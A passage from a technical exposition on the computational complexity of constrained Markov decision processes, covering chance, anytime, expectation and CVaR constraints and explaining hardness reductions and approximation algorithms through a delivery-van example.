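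An algorithm for the budget problem only reports whether a probability reaches a given threshold. But each probability here is a multiple of $1/2^n$, so a binary search can find it exactly in about $n$ runs of the algorithm. With sixty customers, finding both probabilities takes about 120 runs.

Counting the groups of numbers that add up exactly to a target is as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* (Haase and Kiefer, 2015) uses an earlier result that translates any formula into a list of numbers and a target, so that the number of groups that reach the target equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast algorithm for the budget problem could therefore decide whether more than half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a formula, which is a standard PP-complete problem. This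 is a Turing reduction, so it may use the answers to many instances of the budget problem.

PP contains all of NP and is probably much larger. A list of 300 Facebook friends is easy to check, but there is apparently no similarly short proof that a van stays within budget on 95% of days. If the budget problem were in NP, a theorem of Seinosuke Toda would imply that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of NP, collapses to a low level. Most complexity theorists do not expect this.

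The same paper applies this result to computer networks. A message travels along a fixed route, and each link adds an independent random delay. Deciding whether the message arrives by its deadline with a given probability is also PP-complete.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

A planner can still estimate the probability of overspending by simulation. Suppose that the true probability is $p$, and that a share $\hat p$ of $N$ independent simulated trips go over budget. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

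$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Therefore, $\ln(2/\eta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ trips are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. For an error below one percentage point with 99% confidence, 26,492 trips are enough. This number doesn't depend on how many customers there are or how many digits their fuel needs have.

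This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns exact thresholds. With sixty customers, one extra group of callers changes the probability by $2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$. Detecting such a difference by simulation would take about $10^{36}$ trips.

The planner can leave a margin. If the limit is 5%, it might accept a policy only if at most 4% of the 26,492 simulated trips overspend. A policy that breaks the limit then passes with probability at most 0.5%. A policy that overspends on 3% of trips or fewer almost always passes, but one that overspends on 4.5% will probably fail even though it is feasible. Very strict limits need more trips. To be 95% confident that the probability of overspending is below one in a million, the planner would have to simulate about three million trips and find that none overspend.

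Simulation helps much less with finding a policy. A map with 1,000 locations and five roads out of each has about $10^{699}$ stationary deterministic policies. Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 8 million simulated trips per policy would be enough to estimate every policy's probability of overspending to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate. A planner can simulate that many trips for one policy but cannot test every policy.

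### Choosing the policy as well

Haase and Kiefer proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for acyclic processes if the planner also has to choose the policy. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains PP, and therefore NP.

The proof that the problem is in PSPACE uses the same recursion as Xu and Mannor but does not store a table. The algorithm explores one possible future at a time and keeps only the current branch in memory. This saves memory but not time, since two actions and two outcomes at each of 40 steps give about $10^{24}$ branches.

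The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a running total. The first player wins if the final total equals a target, and the second tries to prevent this. For example, if the list is 5, 2, 2 and the target is 7, the first player can force a win by adding the 5 and then adding the last 2 only if the second player did not add the first 2. In general, deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

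Haase and Kiefer replace the second player with coin tosses. The coins can produce every possible sequence of replies, so the first player can force a win exactly when some policy hits the target with probability one. However, a budget only caps the total, so the agent also needs a reason to avoid low totals.

In the proof, each cost gives the agent a chance to succeed. When the agent incurs a cost of $k$, the process ends immediately with probability $k/M$, where $M$ is very large. The agent succeeds if its total is within budget then, and it always overspends if it reaches the end of the list. With a budget of 7 and $M = 10{,}000$, a total of 7 gives a chance of success of about 0.07%, and a total of 5 gives about 0.05%. Costs that take the total over budget add nothing to this chance. The agent therefore achieves the highest conceivable probability of success only if it spends exactly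 the budget however the coins land. The full proof also adds a fixed cost to each step and chooses the numbers so that the approximations do not affect the answer.

The result also fits the earlier finding that the best policy may have to depend on past spending. If the best policy depended only on the state, a planner could guess the policy, write it down and check it with an algorithm for PP. PSPACE would then equal a class that complexity theorists believe is smaller.

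### Processes that can loop

In some processes, the same state can recur any number of times before the end. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) uses airport security as an example. In a version with slightly different details, 90% of passengers take a standard check of 20 minutes. The others take an extended check of 25 minutes, followed by a 20% chance of an extra 5-minute screening, and each extra screening carries the same chance of another. The average is under 21 minutes, but 0.4% of passengers take more than 30 minutes. The airport would have to allow 35 minutes for 99.9% of passengers to finish in time.

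A quantile query is a search for the smallest budget that is sufficient with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer show that it is about as hard as checking whether a given budget is sufficient with that probability, because a planner can find the smallest one by binary search.

With loops, a short description can produce enormous numbers. Starting from 2 and squaring thirty times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits. Haase and Kiefer show that, for fixed policies with loops, some budget problems are at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. Their proof uses a combination of conditions on the total rather than a single budget. Haase and colleagues later placed the problem in the counting hierarchy, which extends PP as the polynomial hierarchy extends NP. The counting hierarchy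 lies inside PSPACE and is probably smaller, so the problem is unlikely to be PSPACE-hard.

When the planner chooses the policy, the problem is in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Haase and Kiefer prove that it is EXP-complete if the condition may combine several inequalities, such as those requiring a total of exactly 10 litres. P and EXP are known to differ, so this version has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem with a single budget is also EXP-complete.

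| Process | Fixed policy | Planner chooses the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| With loops, single budget | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | PSPACE-hard, in EXP |
| With loops, combined conditions | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | EXP-complete |

Part of the difficulty comes from long horizons rather than from the constraint. A horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the horizon is written in binary, deciding whether a given action is the best first move is EXP-complete, even if the goal is only to maximise expected reward. The problem is also EXP-complete if the goal is to maximise the probability of reaching a target within the horizon, which is then a budget on the number of steps. For expected reward, the problem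 is easy if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the input.

### Several limits on probability

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study policies that must meet several probability limits. A traveller might want to arrive within a given time on 95% of trips and also keep fuel use below a given level on half of them. Each limit applies separately:

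$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}[\text{total cost } i \le B_i] \ge \alpha_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,q.$$

Late trips may not be the ones that use too much fuel, so if each limit holds on 95% of trips, both are guaranteed to hold together on only 90%.

Randomising never helps a planner to satisfy one chance constraint, but it can help with two. Suppose the van must have at least a 50% chance each day of staying within its fuel budget, and the same chance of staying within its toll budget. Taking the tunnel meets the fuel budget but exceeds the toll budget, and taking the mountain road does the opposite. If the planner always picks the same route, the van exceeds one of the budgets every day, but choosing the route by coin toss each morning satisfies both constraints.

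For non-negative costs, Randour and colleagues add the running total of each cost to the state. With 12 entries per cost, as for the ten-litre budget in the previous section, three costs need $12^3 = 1{,}728$ copies of each state, and six need almost three million. If the constraints apply to different destinations, a policy may also have to remember which ones it has reached within budget. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of constraints. If all the constraints limit the same cost on the way to the same destination, the algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, so requiring at most 10 litres on half of all trips and at most 15 on 95% adds little difficulty.

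The difficulty also depends on which feature of the costs each constraint limits:

| Quantity | One constraint | Several constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cost of a single step | Polynomial | Polynomial for one kind of cost; PSPACE-hard for several |
| Long-run average cost per step | Polynomial | Polynomial, or exponential only in the number of constraints, depending on how the average is defined |
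| Total of non-negative costs | Pseudo-polynomial, PSPACE-hard | Exponential in the number of constraints, pseudo-polynomial in the budgets |
| Total of costs with either sign | Decidability unknown | Undecidable with four kinds of cost |

A long-run average is easier to handle because early costs stop affecting it. The average depends on where the process eventually settles, so the planner does not need to keep a running total.

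If some costs are negative, as when the van refuels, and trips may be arbitrarily long, the problem with four kinds of cost is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This holds even if all the constraints must be met with probability one. Randour and colleagues prove this by making a policy simulate a program with two counters. One cost equals the first counter and another equals its negative, so keeping both at or below zero forces the counter to be zero. The other two costs do the same for the second counter. Random checks interrupt the program and expose any mistake with positive probability. A policy can satisfy all the constraints if and only if the program runs forever, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether it does. A fixed horizon rules out this undecidability because a planner can, in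 principle, list every possible history.

Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, show that when there is a single cost and it may be negative, an algorithm for the budget problem would also solve the Positivity problem. The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term is at least zero in a sequence where each term is a fixed combination of a few earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. When they wrote, mathematicians had been looking for an algorithm for the Positivity problem for decades.

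Discounted costs cause a different problem, because the discounted total can keep approaching the budget without any finite number of steps settling which side it ends up on. Randour and colleagues do not know of an algorithm that always decides the question exactly, but they give one that may leave cases within $\varepsilon$ of the budget undecided. With one constraint, its running time is pseudo-polynomial and grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

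### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk, unlike a chance constraint, takes the size of an overrun into account because it averages over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives an example with costs of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which occur with probabilities 20%, 35%, 25%, 5% and 15%. The worst 40% of outcomes consist of all the 9s, all the 8s and enough of the 7s to make up the remaining 20%. The conditional value-at-risk at 40% is

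$$\frac{0.15\times 9 + 0.05 \times 8 + 0.20 \times 7}{0.40} = 7.875.$$

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, found that a constraint of this kind can be easy to handle. They consider two objectives, a single reward that depends on which target state a run reaches first and the long-run average reward per step. With only one kind of reward, a planner can solve both in polynomial time, just as it could without the constraint.

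With a single reward at the end, the planner can try every possible cut-off between the worst outcomes and the rest, because there are at most as many cut-offs as target states. For each cut-off, a linear program similar to the one for expected costs finds the probability with which each target state should occur and how much of that probability belongs to the worst outcomes.

With several kinds of reward, the problem becomes NP-hard because mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. In an example by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, one action always earns 5, and another earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The average over the worst 20% of outcomes is 5 for both. If the agent chooses between them by a fair coin toss, 5% of runs earn 0 and the other 15% in the worst 20% earn 5, so the average falls to 3.75. To meet a constraint that requires an average of 5, the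 agent must therefore commit to one action. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use such choices to represent the true and false values in 3-SAT, with a separate kind of reward for each variable and each clause. With a single reward at the end of each run, the problem is polynomial again for any fixed number of kinds of reward.

These results do not carry over to the total cost of a run, which can take exponentially many values. Meggendorfer shows that the best policy for total cost may need exponential memory, because the right action can depend on whether the current run already belongs to the worst cases. If it does, the agent should minimise its expected remaining cost, but near the cut-off a safer action may be better. Meggendorfer's two algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, although a prototype solved several moderately sized models. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in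 Markov decision processes* (2020) gives a pseudo-polynomial method for non-negative totals. The method adds the running total to the state up to a fixed level, beyond which the exact total no longer affects the best decision. It then applies Křetínský and Meggendorfer's algorithm for a single final reward.

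## Two constraints at once, of the same kind or of different kinds

With one expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint, a planner can quickly find a feasible policy or show that none exists. McMahan and Zhu proved that with two anytime constraints, finding any feasible policy is NP-hard, even if the process is deterministic and has only one state and two actions. Unless P = NP, it follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best reward with a feasible policy. McMahan and Zhu compare this to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns, which also has no useful approximation when the distances are arbitrary.

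### Six crossings

Suppose the van has to cross a mountain range six times in a day. Each time, it can drive over the pass, which burns extra fuel, or go through the tunnel, which has a toll. The first crossing takes 3 litres of extra fuel by the pass or costs 3 euros by the tunnel. The amounts for the other five are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, again in litres or euros. The van has 5 litres for the pass and 5 euros for the tunnel, and must never exceed either budget.

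The six numbers add up to 10, so whichever routes the van takes, the fuel it burns in litres, $F$, and the tolls it pays in euros, $T$, satisfy $F + T = 10$. The van can stay within both budgets only if $F$ and $T$ are both exactly 5. For example, it could use the pass for the first and fourth crossings, burning $3 + 2 = 5$ litres, and pay $1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5$ euros for the rest. Of the 64 ways to choose the routes, 10 are feasible.

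If there were only three crossings, costing 4, 4 and 2, the total would still be 10 but no policy would be feasible. The van would burn an even number of litres whichever routes it took, so the closest it could get is 4 litres and 6 euros, or the reverse.

The partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, and it is NP-complete. McMahan and Zhu turn any list $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into a CMDP with $n$ steps. At step $h$, one action adds $x_h$ to the first cost and the other adds it to the second. Both budgets are half the sum of the list. A deterministic policy sorts the numbers into two groups. If the policy is feasible, neither group adds up to more than half the total, so each must add up to exactly half. Conversely, any even split gives a feasible policy. Randomising does not help, because every sequence of choices a randomised policy might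 make must stay within both budgets.

McMahan and Zhu extend the result to approximation by adding a reward of 1 at the last step and counting the value of an infeasible policy as minus infinity. Any algorithm that guarantees a finite value whenever a feasible policy exists then solves the partition problem. Because the costs are nonnegative, the proof also covers two almost-sure constraints, or one almost-sure and one anytime constraint.

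As with the knapsack problem, the difficulty depends on the costs being large numbers. If each of sixty crossings costs a whole number of litres or euros up to 10, the fuel total has at most 601 possible values, so a computer can find an even split by filling in a small table. In general, two budgets require a table entry for each possible pair of totals. For 50 steps and costs with 8 binary digits, the earlier bound of 25,600 totals becomes about 655 million pairs.

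### Why a second budget makes the difference

A planner can test a single budget by finding the lowest possible cost. The van can burn no fuel by always taking the tunnel, and pay no tolls by always taking the pass. Each budget can therefore be met on its own, even when the crossings cost 4, 4 and 2 and no policy meets both. Together, the budgets require $F \le 5$ and $10 - F \le 5$, so $F = 5$. An upper and a lower limit on $F$ can thus force an exact total, and it is hard to choose numbers from a given list that add up to an exact total.

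Backward induction also needs a way to tell which of two partial plans is better. A plan that uses 4 litres of fuel and 6 euros in tolls is neither better nor worse than one that uses 6 litres and 4 euros, so the planner has to keep both. If the crossings cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every policy gives a different pair of totals, and none is at least as good as another on both fuel and tolls. Forty crossings give about $10^{12}$ such pairs. McMahan notes that the approximation scheme for one constraint can handle several costs if a single ranking covers every combination of them. Comparing fuel first and using tolls only to break ties would give such a ranking, but two separate budgets do not.

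Two constraints cause no difficulty if the same policy minimises both costs. For example, if carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to fuel use, the policy that burns the least fuel also emits the least, and the planner can check it against both limits.

Finding a feasible policy under two constraints is also closely related to finding the best policy under one. Suppose the van has 10 litres of fuel for the three deliveries in the earlier knapsack example. We can tell whether it can earn at least 20 euros by finding the best reward under the fuel constraint. If the 20 euros become a requirement, the question is the same, but it is now about whether any policy satisfies two constraints. Approximation works only in the first case, because a planner that aims for the highest pay can accept 19.90 euros as nearly optimal, while 19.90 euros violates a requirement of 20.

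### Two constraints on averages

If both limits apply to averages and the policy may randomise, it is easy to find a feasible policy for the six crossings. A fair coin toss each morning decides whether the van takes the pass all day or the tunnel all day, so it averages 5 litres and 5 euros. The same policy works for the crossings that cost 4, 4 and 2, and for any other list, so the existence of a feasible policy no longer implies that the numbers split evenly. But every day the van uses twice the limit on either fuel or money. The linear program for expected costs finds the best feasible policy.

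Since nothing here is random, a deterministic policy's expected totals equal its actual totals. To satisfy both constraints, the policy has to split the numbers evenly, so finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result by using the numbers as probabilities instead of costs. In a version with the van, it makes only one crossing a day, at one of six places chosen at random with probabilities 3/10, 1/10, 1/10, 2/10, 2/10 and 1/10. The van must use the pass at least half the time and the tunnel at least half the time. A deterministic policy fixes a route for each place, so it has to split the six probabilities into two groups that each add up to 1/2. The problem is therefore hard even when the process lasts two steps and every cost is 0 or 1.

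Some processes do provide a fair coin. If it rains on half of all days, independently of everything else, a deterministic policy can take the pass on dry days and the tunnel on wet ones. As long as it remembers the morning's weather, it meets both limits in the original version with six crossings a day. Delgrange and colleagues note that memory can often replace randomisation in this way.

They give several reasons to prefer deterministic policies. Random choices make faults harder to reproduce, people often object to them in medicine, and a manufacturer wants every copy of a product to have the same design. They find the best deterministic stationary policies by writing the problem as a mixed integer program. They computed the trade-offs between objectives for 13 benchmark problems, and their method worked on models with tens of thousands of states, even though the number of possible policies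 often exceeded $10^{10{,}000}$.

### Two chance constraints

When nothing is random, one chance constraint is easy to satisfy, but two can still be hard. McMahan states that feasibility for randomised policies is NP-hard with two constraints of the same type, unless both are expectation constraints. The crossings show why this includes chance constraints.

Suppose the van may burn more than 5 litres on at most a fraction $\delta_1$ of days and pay more than 5 euros on at most a fraction $\delta_2$. If the numbers do not split evenly, the van breaks one of the limits every day, so

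$$\mathbb{P}[F > 5] + \mathbb{P}[T > 5] \ge 1.$$

No policy can then satisfy both constraints if $\delta_1 + \delta_2 < 1$. If the numbers split evenly, the van can follow that split every day and never exceed either budget. Deciding whether a feasible policy exists therefore solves the partition problem. For example, if $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both 5%, a feasible policy must stay within both budgets on at least 90% of days, and its choices on any of those days form an even split.

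If $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is at least 1, the van can satisfy both constraints, whatever the numbers are, by taking the pass all day on a fraction $\delta_1$ of days and the tunnel on the rest. In the earlier example, the van needed a 50% chance of meeting each budget, so $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ was exactly 1.

A planner might instead limit the probability that the van exceeds either budget. The crossings are then hard for every limit below 100%, because the van must stay within both budgets on at least some days.

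### A worst case and an average

A planner may also need to combine constraints of different kinds. McMahan gives the example of a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its average carbon dioxide emissions below a limit, and may suffer excessive wear only with a small probability. These are, respectively, an anytime constraint, an expectation constraint and a chance constraint.

The crossings show that even two of these constraints can be hard to combine. Suppose the van must never burn more than 5 litres, but its tolls only have to average at most 5 euros. The fuel limit forces it to pay at least 5 euros every day, so its tolls can average 5 euros only if it pays exactly that every day, which again requires an even split. A coin toss does not help because the fuel limit rules out any day with tolls below 5 euros. With crossings that cost 4, 4 and 2, the lowest average toll is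 6 euros. Finding a feasible policy under one almost-sure and one expectation constraint is therefore NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomise.

*Expectations or Guarantees?* (2014) shows that the problem can be NP-hard even when both limits apply to the same cost. It considers journeys that must never take longer than one time limit and must take less than another on average. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a commute. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic, so a commuter who must always arrive within an hour cannot drive.

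A variation on the six numbers shows how two limits on the same cost can conflict. Suppose the van is about to make a 1,000-minute journey to fetch a spare part. Before it leaves, the driver can phone up to six local suppliers, and the calls take 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 minutes. For each minute a call takes, it has a 0.2% chance of finding the part, which would make the journey unnecessary. A minute on the phone therefore saves about two minutes of driving on average, but adds a minute to the total if no supplier has the part.

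| Minutes of calls planned | Longest possible total | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,003 | 997.0 |
| 4 | 1,004 | 996.0 |
| 5 | 1,005 | 995.0 |
| 6 | 1,006 | 994.0 |

If the total must never exceed 1,005 minutes, the driver can plan at most 5 minutes of calls. If it must average at most 995.5 minutes, the driver must plan at least 5. The driver must therefore choose calls that add up to exactly 5 minutes. The same construction works for any list of numbers if the journey is long enough. The journey's length needs to grow only in proportion to the square of the list's sum, which at most roughly doubles the number of digits. Choosing the calls at random does not help, because every possible choice must meet the worst-case limit and at least one must do as well as the average, so that choice alone would meet both limits.

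*Expectations or Guarantees?* also gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. The algorithm first finds all the choices that keep the worst-case time within the limit, given the time already spent, and then picks the ones with the lowest average time. The resulting policy may have to keep track of the time spent so far.

The conflict almost disappears if both limits apply to the long-run average reward per step. In an example from *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013), an agent can repeat either of two loops, each two steps long. The safe loop always earns 1 per step. The risky loop earns nothing on its first step and either 9 or −1 on its second, with equal probability, so it averages 2 per step in expectation and −1/2 in the worst case. The agent's long-run average must stay above zero even in the worst case. If the agent takes the risky loop but follows every loss with one safe loop,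 its worst-case average is 1/4 and its expected average is 5/3. By taking the risky loop for longer stretches before it checks its total, the agent can bring the expected average as close to 2 as it likes. This works because the agent can always make up for losses later, which it cannot do when the limit applies to a single day's total.

### A chance constraint and an average

The crossings also cover the combination of a chance constraint and an expectation constraint. Suppose the van may burn more than 5 litres on at most 5% of days, and its tolls must average at most 4.75 euros, which is 95% of 5. On at least 95% of days it burns at most 5 litres, so on those days it pays at least 5 euros. For any allowed probability $\delta$ below 1,

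$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\ge\; 5\,\mathbb{P}[F \le 5] \;\ge\; 5(1-\delta).$$

If the toll budget is exactly $5(1-\delta)$, the van can meet it only by paying exactly 5 euros on every day that it stays within the fuel limit, so its choices on those days split the numbers evenly. Conversely, if an even split exists, the van can follow it on 95% of days and take the pass toll-free all day on the other 5%, which makes its average toll exactly 4.75 euros. Finding a feasible policy is therefore NP-hard for every fixed $\delta$ below 1. If $\delta$ is zero, this is the previous case of an almost-sure constraint and an expectation constraint.

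The toll budget has to shrink as $\delta$ grows, because the van can avoid tolls on the days when it is allowed to exceed the fuel limit. Suppose the crossings cost 4, 4 and 2 euros, the toll budget stays at 5 euros and $\delta$ is 20%. The van could pay 6 euros on 80% of days and nothing on the rest, which averages 4.80 euros and meets the budget even though 4, 4 and 2 cannot be divided into two groups with equal sums. When nothing is random, a deterministic policy cannot use this allowance, because it makes the same choices every day and so would exceed the fuel limit every day. A toll budget of 5 euros therefore gives the same hardness result for deterministic policies.

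### Packing with two limits

Some problems with two budgets can still be approximated. In the two-dimensional knapsack problem, each item has two weights and the bag has a limit for each, just as a van might have limits on both the weight and the volume of its parcels. An empty van is always feasible, and removing a parcel from a feasible load keeps it feasible. McMahan (2024) credits Frieze and Clarke with approximation algorithms for packing problems of this kind.

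The planner can guess the most valuable parcels in the best load and fill the remaining space using a linear program. The linear program may split parcels, but with two limits it has an optimal solution that splits at most two, and the planner leaves those out. If the planner guessed the four most valuable parcels correctly, each split parcel is worth at most a quarter of the best load, so the van still earns at least half the highest possible pay. With 100 parcels, there are about four million guesses of up to four, so the planner can try them all. To guarantee 90% of the best pay, it would have to guess twenty parcels, which gives more than $10^{20}$ possibilities. For any fixed error, the running time is polynomial in the number of parcels, but it grows exponentially as the error shrinks.

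An FPTAS is impossible here unless P = NP. Suppose six parcels weigh 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 kilograms and take up 1, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 units of space, so that each parcel's weight and volume add up to 4. The limits are 5 kilograms and 7 units, and each parcel pays 1 euro. Four parcels can never fit, because their weight and volume would add up to 16 and the limits add up to 12. Three parcels fit only if they weigh exactly 5 kilograms. The parcels that weigh 3, 1 and 1 do, so the best pay is 3 euros. An algorithm that guaranteed 90% of the best pay would have to find three such parcels. With $n$ parcels built in the same way, an algorithm with an error below $2/n$ would decide whether some half of the parcels has exactly half the total weight. This version of the partition problem is also NP-hard, and an FPTAS would solve it in polynomial time.

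A van that accepts or refuses parcels one at a time is a CMDP with two anytime constraints, so approximation is possible for some problems of this type. But an easily found feasible policy does not guarantee that approximation is possible. Suppose the van with six crossings can cancel the rest of its day at any point at no cost, but earns 100 euros only if it completes all six. Cancelling at once is always feasible and earns nothing. The best feasible pay is 100 euros if the numbers split evenly and zero otherwise, so an algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best pay would solve the partition problem. Refusing a parcel loses only that parcel's pay, whereas cancelling a single crossing loses the whole 100 euros.

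## Algorithms that allow a small violation

Suppose the first of the van's six mountain crossings takes 3.001 litres of fuel or 3.001 euros in tolls instead of 3. The six amounts now add up to 10.001, so each budget is 5.0005. No policy is feasible, because the fuel and toll totals would have to be equal, and only the one that includes the first crossing ends in .001. But the van can burn 5.001 litres and pay 5 euros in tolls, exceeding the fuel budget by only half a millilitre. A planner who accepts this plan doesn't need to know whether the list splits evenly. The planner can also ignore digits that are too small to matter, which makes the tables that were too large for costs with many digits manageable. With a fixed number of constraints and costs that are not too large, planning then takes polynomial time.

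### Rounding costs down

The simplest method finds randomised policies. The planner chooses an allowed overrun $\varepsilon$ and rounds the cost of every step down to a multiple of $\ell = \varepsilon/H$. If $\hat c_h$ is the rounded cost, each step loses less than $\ell$, so on every trip

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat c_h \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \;<\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat c_h + \varepsilon.$$

With three deliveries and an allowed overrun of 1.5 litres, the rounding unit is half a litre. Deliveries that burn 6.2 and 4.3 litres round down to 6 and 4, so they fit a ten-litre budget even though the van burns 10.5 litres.

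The planner adds the rounded running total $k$ to the state, charges a cost of 1 if the final total is over budget, and limits the expected charge to $\delta$. This gives the linear program for expected costs with a larger set of states and one extra constraint:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{k > B} q_{H+1}(s,k) \le \delta,$$

where $q_{H+1}(s,k)$ is the probability of finishing in state $s$ with a rounded total of $k$.

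The guarantee follows from two inequalities that hold for every policy:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h c_h > B + \varepsilon\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{P}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \hat c_h > B\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{P}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h c_h > B\Big].$$

The second inequality implies that every policy satisfying the original constraint also satisfies the rounded one. The program can therefore choose the best feasible policy, so its solution earns at least $V^*$. The first inequality implies that the solution's cost exceeds $B + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. With a ten-litre budget, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the van has at most a 5% chance of burning more than 10.01 litres on a trip. If the program has no solution, no policy satisfies the original constraint.

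The planner does not need to exceed the allowed probability $\delta$, because it never rounds probabilities. The probabilities are variables in the linear program, which can divide $\delta$ among the branches of a trip in any proportions.

The same program can combine different kinds of constraint. The planner keeps a separate running total for each chance constraint. An almost-sure constraint is a chance constraint with $\delta = 0$, and for an anytime constraint the planner removes every state in which the rounded running total is over budget. An expectation constraint needs no running total, so the planner can use its exact costs and satisfy it exactly. For the vehicle with limits on fuel, average emissions and wear, the program tracks only fuel and wear, and only those two budgets need slack.

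If the largest and smallest costs of a step differ by $R$, each total has about $H^2R/\varepsilon$ possible values. With $m$ totals, the program has about

$$HSA\,\Big(\frac{H^2R}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{m}$$

variables. For 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, a cost range of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 200,000 variables with one total and 200 million with two.

For anytime constraints, McMahan and Zhu also round costs down and add the running totals to the state, but they don't need a linear program. They forbid any action that could take a rounded total over budget, then find the best remaining policy by backward induction. They also limit how far refuelling can lower the recorded total, because once the van has enough fuel that it can't run out in the remaining steps, the exact amount no longer matters. The resulting policy is deterministic, earns at least the best feasible reward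 and never exceeds the budget by more than $\varepsilon$.

### The 2011 version

Xu and Mannor had already used both parts of this method for different problems. They used the linear program for chance constraints with whole-number rewards, and rounding to maximise the probability of reaching a target.

They round rewards down, which has the same effect as rounding costs up, so their guarantee compares the resulting policy with others that must reach a target higher by $\varepsilon$. A planner who first lowers the target $V$ by $\varepsilon$ gets a policy $\hat\pi$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

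$$\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}[X \ge V - \varepsilon] \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}^{\pi}[X \ge V].$$

If some policy reaches the target with the required probability, $\hat\pi$ gets within $\varepsilon$ of the target with at least that probability. This solves the feasibility problem with the target relaxed by $\varepsilon$ and the required probability unchanged.

When the goal is also to maximise the average reward, Xu and Mannor remark only that discretisation can approximate the general case to arbitrary precision. They give no error bound, but one follows from the two inequalities above.

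### Passing budgets to later states

The linear program often produces a randomised policy, whereas McMahan's 2025 algorithm can find deterministic policies for any fixed number of constraints, of the same or different kinds. The 2024 scheme for a single constraint adds to each state a demand for the value that the agent must still earn. The 2025 algorithm is similar, but it adds an artificial budget for the cost that the agent may still incur.

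Under an expectation constraint, an agent in state $s$ with artificial budget $b$ chooses an action $a$ and a budget $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, such that

$$c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'} \le b.$$

Suppose the van may burn 5 more litres on average, the next road burns 1 litre, and the pass beyond it is open half the time. The planner could allow 4 litres whether the pass is open or closed, or it could allow 2 litres if the pass is open and 6 if it is closed, since $1 + 0.5\times 2 + 0.5\times 6 = 5$. An almost-sure constraint replaces the average of the next budgets with their maximum, so the planner could allow at most 4 litres in each case.

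For a chance constraint, the artificial budget is a probability of overspending. In the earlier example with a 5% allowance, the planner could allow a 2% chance of overspending when the pass is open and an 8% chance when it is closed. The state must also include the fuel used so far, so the agent can tell at the end whether it has overspent.

The 2024 scheme minimises cost, so it cannot handle two separate budgets. The 2025 algorithm maximises reward, which is a single number, and checks each cost against its own budget, so it doesn't need to compare fuel with tolls.

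Let $U_h(s,b)$ be the highest reward available from state $s$ with budget $b$. The planner computes it backwards from the last step:

$$U_h(s,b) = \max_{a,\,(b_{s'})}\Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[U_{h+1}(s',b_{s'})\big]\Big\},$$

where the average runs over the possible next states and the maximum covers only choices that satisfy the budget condition. As in the 2024 scheme, this calculation includes a knapsack problem and is therefore NP-hard.

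The planner again considers the next states one at a time. Let $F$ be the expected cost already promised to the earlier ones, and let $G_t(F)$ be the highest expected reward from states $t, \dots, S$. For an expectation constraint,

$$G_t(F) = \max_{b_t}\Big\{P_h(t\mid s,a)\,U_{h+1}(t,b_t) + G_{t+1}\big(F + P_h(t\mid s,a)\,b_t\big)\Big\}.$$

After the last state, $G_{S+1}(F)$ is 0 if $c_h(s,a) + F \le b$ and minus infinity otherwise. Other constraints use a different rule for updating $F$, such as taking a maximum.

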